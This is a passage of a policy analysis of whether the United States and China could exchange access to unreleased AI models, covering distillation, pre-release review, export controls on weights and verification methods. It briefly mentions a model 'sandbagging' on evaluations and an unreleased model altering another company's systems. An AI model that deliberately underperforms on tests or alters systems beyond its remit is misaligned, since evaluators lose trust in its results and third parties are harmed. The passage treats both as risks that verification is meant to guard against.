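The American case is that previously published weights don't reveal current internal work, so they can't be exchanged for access to American internal work. American models are also more advanced, and showing them would be riskier, since a rival that obtained Mythos Preview would gain a tool as well as information. Bessent went further after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

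The point about old releases is correct, but it applies to both countries. Beijing knows even less about unreleased American models, because it can't use a published version of the flagship as a starting point. If ignorance of a rival's internal work is a problem, both sides have a reason to disclose something. The argument from cost is stronger, but it mainly applies to handing over weights. It is much weaker against a Chinese request for a summary of test results, or for notice that a model has passed a danger threshold.

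### Whether China already takes access through distillation

American officials also answer that Chinese developers have already taken skills from American models without permission, through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer needs only black-box access to the stronger model, and its own model acquires some of the same skills.

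The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way on Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that senior officials have become more vocal in calling distillation intellectual property theft. MacCarthy says that American authorities have accepted and amplified the industry's reports of theft, and that the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. If the accusations are right, China has given white-box access to its models but has also gained a good deal from black-box access to American ones, so the exchange so far has been less one-sided than a comparison of published weights suggests.

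A Chinese negotiator could reply that these are accusations against companies, and that nobody can prove from a model's weights how its developer trained it. The negotiator could add that Moonshot published Kimi K3, so if the model did learn from Fable, any American company can download what it learned. That would not satisfy Anthropic, which would still lose customers to a cheaper rival built partly on its work. These are hypothetical replies, but Chinese authorities have made a security complaint of their own. They told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that, they say, let the United States monitor what users do.

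Both governments need to be consistent about whether China is responsible for what its companies do. If Washington blames China for distillation by Chinese companies, it can't easily dismiss their release of weights as the act of private companies. Likewise, Beijing can't easily claim credit for the releases and disown the distillation. An American could still point out that Moonshot chose to publish Kimi K3, while Anthropic never agreed to let anyone train on Fable's answers. The US therefore has a stronger case for complaining about distillation than China has for claiming it is owed something for published weights.

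Distillation gives China no view of unreleased American models, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. But it gives American companies a reason to keep more models internal. It also complicates any deal on black-box access, because the answers an evaluator collects could be used to train a model. The two sides would need to limit the number of questions, and perhaps have the host country keep the full answers and release only the scores.

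### What Washington could promise

The US government itself has only limited access to unreleased American models. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. According to Asia Society, developers whose models pass a classified cyber benchmark are encouraged to give agencies up to 30 days of access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, but CAISI can't block a release.

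Axios reports that companies can submit closed models under agreed security terms, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Washington therefore cannot use its own review to examine Chinese models before release.

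A government that has to ask its own companies for access to their models is badly placed to promise that access to a rival. The framework also suggests an upper limit on what China could reasonably demand, since Beijing would struggle to justify longer access to an American model than American agencies get.

If each side gave the other white-box access to its models 30 days before launch, the United States would gain even from models whose weights are later published. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launch, so CAISI would have had the model 42 days before it could download it. China would gain more, because without a deal it never gets the weights of a closed American model. Beijing might also find the promise easier to keep than Washington would. China already reviews AI systems before deployment to control their content, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily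 adapt that process to safety.

Washington can't readily grant access to a model, but it has shown that it can stop it. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests. On 12 June the government ordered the company to limit both models to US citizens. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, notes that this would have excluded even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use altogether. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said it had 90 minutes to do so.

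Accounts of the motive differ. Albergotti's source said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune describes a warning from Amazon, which had found a way around the safeguards. It also reports that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the weakness was narrow.

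The government partly reversed the order after two weeks. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

A government that cut off its allies' access over a possible security problem is unlikely to give a Chinese agency deeper access to the same kind of model. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States. The episode also makes hosted access less attractive to China, which would know that Washington could end it in an evening, whereas the United States will keep its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro whatever Beijing does.

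### The US-China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Bessent said the aim was to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. The governments had tried before, in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel ended with the change of American president.

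American and Chinese teams discussed AI again around their trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). During the visit, the two sides agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

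Neither part of the agreement gives access to a model, but the incident channel could lead to a request for information about one. If an unreleased American model altered a Chinese bank's systems, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did to another company's, Beijing would presumably ask what the model was, what else it could do and whether the developer had stopped it. Washington would want the same answers about a Chinese model. Answering would give away much less than granting access, and refusing to answer after real damage would be harder to defend than refusing a general request.

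Trump was less keen on cooperation than the agreement implied. Reuters published *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* on 26 September 2026. Three days later, Trump said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent was more specific about the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This covers unreleased models, but each side would get the other's methods, not its results. Even the methods need some protection, because CAISI would have to explain how it designs a private test without revealing the test.

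Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their talks in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted reasonable AI rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, although in Shenzhen he had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

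MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models and China's open-source policy out of the dialogue. They want each government to share what it knows about testing and reducing risks, without making its own precautions depend on what the other does. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they cite, would go further and seek agreements that put some limits on both countries' AI. MacCarthy and Schonander's more modest proposal is closer to what the governments have done. It also avoids the dispute over the four standards, because neither side would owe the other anything that had to be measured. But it would leave each side knowing little more about the other's unreleased models than it does now.

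### Whether any government has asked

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly asked for access to a rival's unreleased models. The nearest case is one reported by MacCarthy and Schonander, in which a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and Amodei refused. But this was a think tank asking a company, and selected organisations were already using the model.

We can only infer why neither government has asked publicly, though either could have asked in private. Washington may see little point, since a request would invite Beijing to ask for the better American models in return. Beijing may not want to answer questions about what Moonshot and DeepSeek are training, or to admit that it needs to see the American models. It may also expect a refusal.

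A request would also raise the question of who does the testing. Asia Society finds that neither country has an agency with both the technical skill to evaluate leading models and the authority to act on the results. The interested bodies in China include the army and the Ministry of State Security, and the United States would not want either to test Mythos. Beijing would similarly object to the National Security Agency, which both carries out cyberattacks and defends against them, and is likely to insist on a major role in assessing American models.

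## Checking claims about unreleased models against published weights

A government could answer a rival's questions about its unreleased models by stating, for example, that a certain data centre runs only published models, but the rival would have little reason to believe this without checking. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a developer declares is what the developer says it is, and that the developer has not left out any other large-scale work. Published weights help a good deal in checking declared work, because both sides have an identical copy of the model and can compare results against it. They help much less in finding undeclared work.

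### Rerunning logged work on the public weights

Suppose Moonshot declares that one of its data centres only serves Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers. It logs the input, output and settings of every request. American inspectors pick entries at random and run the same inputs through the weights they downloaded from Hugging Face. If the outputs match, K3.1 Pro could have produced them. If they don't, Moonshot was running something else or kept a faulty log. The same check could test Liang Wenfeng's reported claim to investors that DeepSeek deploys the same model it publishes.

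Inspectors don't need to rerun everything. If a fraction f of the entries came from another model, a randomly chosen entry is honest with probability 1 − f, and n entries are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the log entries are false, checking 300 samples gives about a 95% chance of catching the developer. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to about 26%. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that 3,200 samples would raise it to about 96%. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a busy data centre needs about as many samples as a quiet one.

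However, f counts entries regardless of length, so a developer could hide a lot of computing in a few very long requests. Inspectors should therefore give longer entries a higher chance of selection. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise false entries. If they recognise only half, the 95% falls to 78%.

### Small differences between machines

Even honest entries don't always match. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one set of tests in which four of 20 repeated runs differed from the original. If honest runs differed that often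 and inspectors insisted on exact matches, 300 samples would produce about 60 false alarms.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get round this by checking one token at a time. Most services choose tokens partly at random. The software adds random noise to the model's score for each possible token and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can recreate it. The total for token i is

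zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the noise and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. The inspector feeds the logged answer through the published model and sees whether each logged token had the highest total. If it didn't, the inspector measures how far it fell short. A small shortfall is probably rounding, while many large ones suggest a different model. One early difference doesn't spoil the comparison, because the inspector always continues from the logged text.

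Karvonen and colleagues tested three fairly small models from Meta and Alibaba and found that over 98% of tokens matched between machines running the claimed model. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the right model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. An entirely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy, but a lightly retrained version of the published model might be harder, and that could be exactly what a developer wants to hide. Small changes were also harder to detect when the inspector and the developer used different chips. A simple attempt to fool the test failed, but a state could put much more effort into cheating.

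Cankaya tries to remove the need for any tolerance. The differences are mostly predictable. With the same weights, type of chip, software, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together, repeated runs usually agreed to the last bit. *EigenAI* (2026) similarly treats the chip's architecture, the prompt and the seed as inputs that determine a model's output. If the developer logs all these details, inspectors don't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced calculations from a small Qwen model on Nvidia chips. Checking 3,200 samples a day from a model with 100 billion active weights, about as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro has, would take roughly three server processors, or at least 30 with the overhead of imitating the chips.

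This work covers only Nvidia chips, so it does not show that inspectors could do the same for Huawei's, which some Chinese developers use. The program also doesn't yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which include most leading models, Kimi among them. And a few models do vary between runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking did so because the software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. A developer could fix this by changing its software, but it would have to agree to.

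### What the log leaves out

Moonshot could cheat by using a secret model for its real work, then running the same requests through K3.1 Pro and logging those answers instead. Every sample would then match the published model's output. The extra computing would be expensive, but a state might pay for it. Inspectors would need their own record of the data leaving the building to catch this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures all traffic in and out of a group of AI chips for later checking.

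A traffic record still wouldn't show everything that happened inside. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and send nothing out. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency).

Efficiency is the weak point because real workloads never reach a chip's theoretical peak, and inspectors can only estimate how close they come. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, so a 10% error could hide about 0.7 million chip-hours a month. Over four months, that would add up to roughly what DeepSeek used to train V3.

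Another option is to make training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during a big training run. A data centre that claims only to serve a published model would lose little by accepting this limit.

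None of these measures applies to a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, they would have to track chips from the factory onwards, or rely on spies and whistleblowers.

### Filing a sealed commitment

A simpler method could help establish how long developers keep finished models before publishing them, which outsiders can now only guess. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make another file that matches it.

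Moonshot could therefore give American officials the hash of a finished model without revealing the weights. When it published the model, the officials would calculate the hash of the downloaded files and compare it with the one Moonshot had filed. A match would prove that those exact weights existed by the filing date. If Moonshot had filed the hash of K3.1 Pro on 1 September, the model's publication on 4 November would have shown that Moonshot had held it for at least 64 days. The true period could be longer, because Moonshot might have waited before filing.

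If the developer makes even a last safety change, or stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, the published files won't match the filed hash, so it would have to file a new hash for each version. But a developer that files 50 hashes can later point to whichever gives the most convenient date and not mention the rest. The two governments could limit this by requiring developers to explain every hash that never matched a published model. They could also require developers to file at least 30 days before publishing, so that a missing hash would be obvious on release day.

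If a developer never publishes a model, a rival state has no published weights to check claims against. If OpenAI had filed a hash of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, China couldn't have told from the hash how capable the model was, or even whether the hash came from a model or some other file. A developer that wanted to hide a model could also choose not to file a hash.

The hash becomes useful again if inspectors later get supervised access to the weights. They can then check that the developer has brought the model it registered and not a weaker substitute.

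### Trying out a test on a published model

To find out what an unreleased model can do, a rival has to test it somewhere that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster in which the inspectors supply and secure the machines, while the developer's side controls the surrounding room and checks everything that leaves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both governments have verified. The two sides could calibrate such a facility on published models, which are already familiar, before anyone brings in an unreleased one.

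Suppose the two sides agree on 500 hacking tasks. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory each test GLM-5.3 at home, then test it together in the facility. If it solves about 40% of the tasks in all three places, the facility is probably not distorting the results much. Scores from two honest runs could differ by up to about 6 percentage points by chance, so the two sides should also use the weights, which both have, to compare the answers token by token. The developer then brings in its unreleased model, and only the scores leave the facility. If the model solves 70% of the tasks, the rival learns that the model is well ahead of GLM-5.3 on them.

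The scores would reveal very little else. A pass or fail for each of 500 tasks is 500 bits, or about 63 bytes, while the weights of K3.1 Pro would fill about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. As long as only the results can leave the facility, nobody can smuggle the weights out.

A successful trial with GLM-5.3 does not guarantee a fair test of the next model, which might need different tools to do its best. The new model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly when it recognises a test. Inspectors can look for sandbagging in a published model by retraining it however they like, but in the facility they could use only the tests the developer had agreed to.

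The developer also chooses which model to submit for testing. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the test match those the developer deploys, which the two sides could do by comparing hashes. That would catch a developer that tested a weak model and deployed a strong one in the same data centre, but not one that kept the strong model somewhere else.

### What the checks would cost a closed state

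The lack of a public copy matters most for recomputation. If OpenAI declared that a data centre ran only GPT-6 Astra, Chinese inspectors would have no weights on which to rerun the log. OpenAI would have to put the weights in a secured facility or prove, without showing them, that Astra had produced the answers in the log.

Such proofs exist, but they are slow. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a system in which the developer first registers a commitment to its weights, then, for each answer, seals the calculation in pieces and proves a sample of them. In a test with Llama 2 70B, an old Meta model, the proof covered five of 163 pieces, and someone without the weights could check it in 46 seconds. But registering the model took 5.4 hours, and producing and proving one answer took 13.9 hours. At that rate, 300 answers would take the machine 174 days, and the model is tiny by current standards.

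Other designs give weaker guarantees. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the owner publishes a commitment to the model and proves that its answers stay within an agreed numerical distance of that model's answers. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company logs hashes of the model's internal numbers, and a customer reruns selected parts inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip. This avoids heavy mathematics, but both sides have to trust the chip.

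A closed state gives up almost nothing by filing a hash, but the hash is almost useless to a rival unless supervised access follows. When a state publishes its models, rivals can check its hashes against each release. The two sides are more evenly placed for calibration, since American developers could run the trial on Muse Spark Open or any Chinese open-weight model. The risk starts when an unreleased model is brought into the building, and Chinese developers would face that risk too.

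### Secrecy and the problem of proving a negative

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to show compliance is thought to make a state less secure. They call it the central political challenge for some agreements. The trade-off applies even when the weights are public. Moonshot's logs, for example, would contain its customers' questions. Exact recomputation would also require Moonshot to say which chips it used, and according to Cankaya, the rounding errors would tend to expose a false answer. A Chinese company running on chips that American export controls forbid would have a strong reason to refuse to say.

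A closed state mainly fears theft of the weights. "Confidential computing", a security feature of some chips, is meant to let an agreed program read encrypted data that neither side's staff can see. But Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Washington would be unlikely to trust it with Mythos Preview. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose intrusive inspections led by the United States and China, and accept that these could leak sensitive information.

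Negative claims are harder still to prove. A developer can show that it has a certain model by producing it, but it has nothing to produce that would show it has no better one. Inspectors have to rule out every place where a better model could be, and a cheat needs only the one they check worst. Suppose they have a 95% chance of spotting false log entries, a 60% chance of noticing that entries are missing, and a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. A sensible cheat would build the data centre, and raising the number of samples from 300 to 3,000 would improve only the chance of spotting false entries.

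### What exists so far

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Rerunning answers with some tolerance | Karvonen and colleagues tested it and released the software |
| Exact recomputation | Cankaya tested it on Nvidia chips, but not for training |
| Proofs that need no weights | Tested on a 70-billion-weight model, but very slow |
| Hashing a model's files | Routine; a filing system between governments is only an idea |
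| Confidential evaluation | UK AISI ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation |
| Device that records all of a cluster's traffic | Outline design |
| Data centre that both governments trust | Proposal |

Verification works best for checking declared work. The methods for showing that there is no undeclared work are still missing, and they depend on equipment and buildings that rival governments would need to inspect together. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites.

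Less technical methods are available sooner. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready, if governments allow them. Baker and colleagues point out that large models take hundreds of people to build, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529. A state could limit a secret project to a small, loyal group, but that would make the work harder.

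Published models also allow a first trial in which neither side risks secret weights. American and Chinese evaluators could run Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open in a shared facility and invite experts from both countries to try to steal the weights or falsify the scores. If someone succeeded, the two governments would learn about the flaw, and any stolen weights would be files that anyone can download. The trial should use public test questions, since CAISI would not want to lose its private ones.

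## Whether a state can stop its developers publishing weights

American evaluators can test China's best public models without asking permission, but only as long as Chinese developers keep publishing them. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued a draft, Announcement 48, that could give Beijing control over some of those releases. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment.

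### What the draft prohibits and what needs a licence

The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The law calls technologies that need a licence "restricted".

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises both lists. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also prohibit exports of high-performance AI agents used in those settings, and of large models that a company offers as a service after training them on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

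The restricted list includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. It also includes the core technology of the most advanced large models, including their weights, source code and design. A model counts as one of the most advanced if training it took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or if it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

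A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", a broader class than core data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes this as an extra condition for restricting a 2-trillion-parameter model, but both law firms list it separately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a developer can avoid this entry if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several conditions on safety and on what the model can reproduce. The model could still need a licence because of its size.

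The data rules would give Beijing a lot of discretion. If Beijing said it had blocked a release because of core data, Washington could not check whether that was the real reason.

### Which models pass the thresholds

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimates. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The figure of 10²⁶ also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's SB 53, so the ministries may have borrowed it.

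More models pass the parameter threshold. ChinaTalk lists Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Three days after that count, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and also passes the threshold.

A model can be far above one threshold and far below the other because of how developers build it. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text.

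Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the model used all its parameters for every token, 6 trillion tokens would have been enough. Chinese developers are short of chips and often choose designs like Kimi's, so a rule based only on compute would miss their best models.

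Developers choose how large to make a model, so ChinaTalk points out that they could avoid the parameter threshold by staying just below 2 trillion. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no models above the threshold in October, although ChinaTalk expected their next releases to cross it. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence to export their weights unless Beijing raised the threshold.

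The top-ten condition is the vaguest. A model could qualify through overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. A DeepSeek model with fewer than 2 trillion parameters might need a licence because so many people use it. The condition applies at the time of export, so a model might need a licence at launch but not a year later, when newer ones have overtaken it.

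### When publishing counts as an export

China's commerce ministry says in its published questions and answers that the main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. How a model is treated therefore depends on how foreign users get it.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
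| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| On a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Through the first publication of its weights | Needs a licence, which the ministry says would be automatic |
| Through weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The draft thus applies mainly to white-box access and doesn't restrict black-box access. If Beijing refused to license a new model's weights, CAISI could still send the model questions through the developer's service, but couldn't run it on CAISI's own servers or remove its refusals.

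The ministry says the restrictions exclude technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This does not exempt a new release, because the weights of a model with 3 trillion parameters are not public until the developer uploads them. The upload would therefore be an export of restricted technology.

To make open-source releases easier, the ministry proposes "automatic licensing" for them and says exports could basically go ahead as soon as companies reported them. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* repeats the assurance in English. But Akin says automatic licensing would apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, and that the ministry has not published all the details. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the proposal as an exemption already in force.

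Even an automatic licence would give the state some control. A developer would have to tell the ministry before releasing a model, and officials could later stop granting licences automatically without adding anything to the catalogue. An American developer faces no comparable requirement before publishing a model.

The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Cheung and Wang say 29 countries joined as founding members in July. To give weights to those countries but not to the United States, Beijing would have to use private contracts instead of open releases, and a single leak would defeat the restriction.

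### Registration and what has happened since

The catalogue is still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports already under way. Announcement 48 requires a company to register when it transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and whenever the ministry asks. The company must name the recipient, destination and purpose, and estimate the value of the deal.

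Registration is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out, and companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no similar temporary system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry is collecting information to help it decide what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include open-source releases.

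The rule on foreign control recalls the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities forced the two companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk says that under the new rules a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration within a week of the announcement. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) attributes the news to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. "Approval" may be too strong, since Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the report identified no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

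MiniMax confirmed that it had registered the open release of some recent and upcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore has advance notice of at least some models that nobody outside MiniMax has seen, though it would not learn how capable they are from a form like this.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement and on the date it had promised, so registration did not stop the release or visibly delay it. The release is better evidence of how the temporary system works than the state media report, because the model is well over the parameter threshold.

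By early December the ministries did not appear to have issued a final catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the changes proposed. This is weak evidence, because the article also describes the consultation as if it were still open and the firm may have written it weeks earlier. The commerce ministry announced other controls in the meantime. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that exporters of some advanced robots will need licences from 29 December.

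### From ministry meetings to a draft

Officials began work on the revision in the first half of 2026, according to the Yuyuan Tantian post, which UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* summarises. The post quotes two lawyers who had compared the October draft with a version from a few months earlier. They said the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed and had adopted several suggestions from companies.

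Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. Transpacifica quotes two of Reuters' sources as saying any restrictions might apply only to future models. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

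Chinese legal scholars had been proposing stricter controls for more powerful models. At a May roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file information with the government. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not release technology that affected national security, or would release it only within strict limits.

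Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models that nobody would be allowed to publish, including those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Cheung and Wang also report that an engineer at Z.ai took the opposite view. He argued that publishing the most advanced weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models.

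The draft is much milder than Chen's and Huang's proposals. A developer with a leading model would automatically get a licence to publish it, instead of facing the security assessment Chen wanted. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a licence, though Huang wanted a ban. Akin's list of AI entries contains nothing on helping people make biological or chemical weapons, although the draft separately bans exports of some techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. If the lawyers are right that companies influenced the text, that may partly explain why it is so mild.

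### Preparing to close, or keeping a lever

The draft can be read as a sign that Beijing is preparing to end open releases of its best models. The thresholds are fixed while models keep growing, so more flagship models will need licences each year. Once every large release goes through the ministry, officials can refuse some. Ding and Anderson quote Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, as saying that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

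Thorbecke argues instead, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so now. The catalogue's history supports this. ChinaTalk describes recent versions as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give China leverage because other countries depend on China for them. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue and so gained a say in any sale.

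Chinese officials and commentators describe the purpose differently. The ministry says the revision is routine, targets no country and protects against misuse by non-state groups. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue can prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. The concern about misuse is credible because several prohibited entries deal with attacks on sensitive systems. It explains the parameter threshold less well, since a model with 2 trillion parameters isn't necessarily good at hacking.

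In July, Webster suggested two signs that the state was restricting open models. Developers would stop publishing their best models, or the models they published would contain limits the government had required. By December, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not stopped. There is partial evidence of required limits, because Tencent and Moonshot removed some offensive cyber abilities from models they released in November, but Ding and Anderson do not report that any official ordered this. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would soon be capable of real harm, so the companies may have had their own reasons.

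So far, Beijing seems more likely to be keeping the power to stop open releases in reserve than planning to end them. The draft makes open releases easier to license than installation on a foreign customer's servers, which would be an odd choice for a government that wanted to end open releases. But the system is less than two months old, and no company is publicly known to have had a release refused. Even if officials now want the licensing powers only for leverage, they could later use them to stop releases. The powers would also make a threat to withhold models more believable, because Beijing would have an established way to carry it out.

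The clearest sign of a change would be Beijing refusing a developer a licence to release a major model. Outsiders might not hear about a refusal, though, because Beijing could make it quietly and the developer could say it had kept the model closed for commercial reasons.

### Companies that close by choice

Alibaba has already chosen not to publish the weights of some of its best models. According to Chinese media reports that Cheung and Wang cite, in January 2026 the company's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from selling access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

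DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing weights in the following months, which Webster took as a sign that Alibaba's decision was its own strategy. Qwen4-Max came out without weights on 16 November, the day after comments on the draft closed. The timing suggests a possible link to the draft, but Alibaba had been withholding the weights of its flagship models since long before the announcement.

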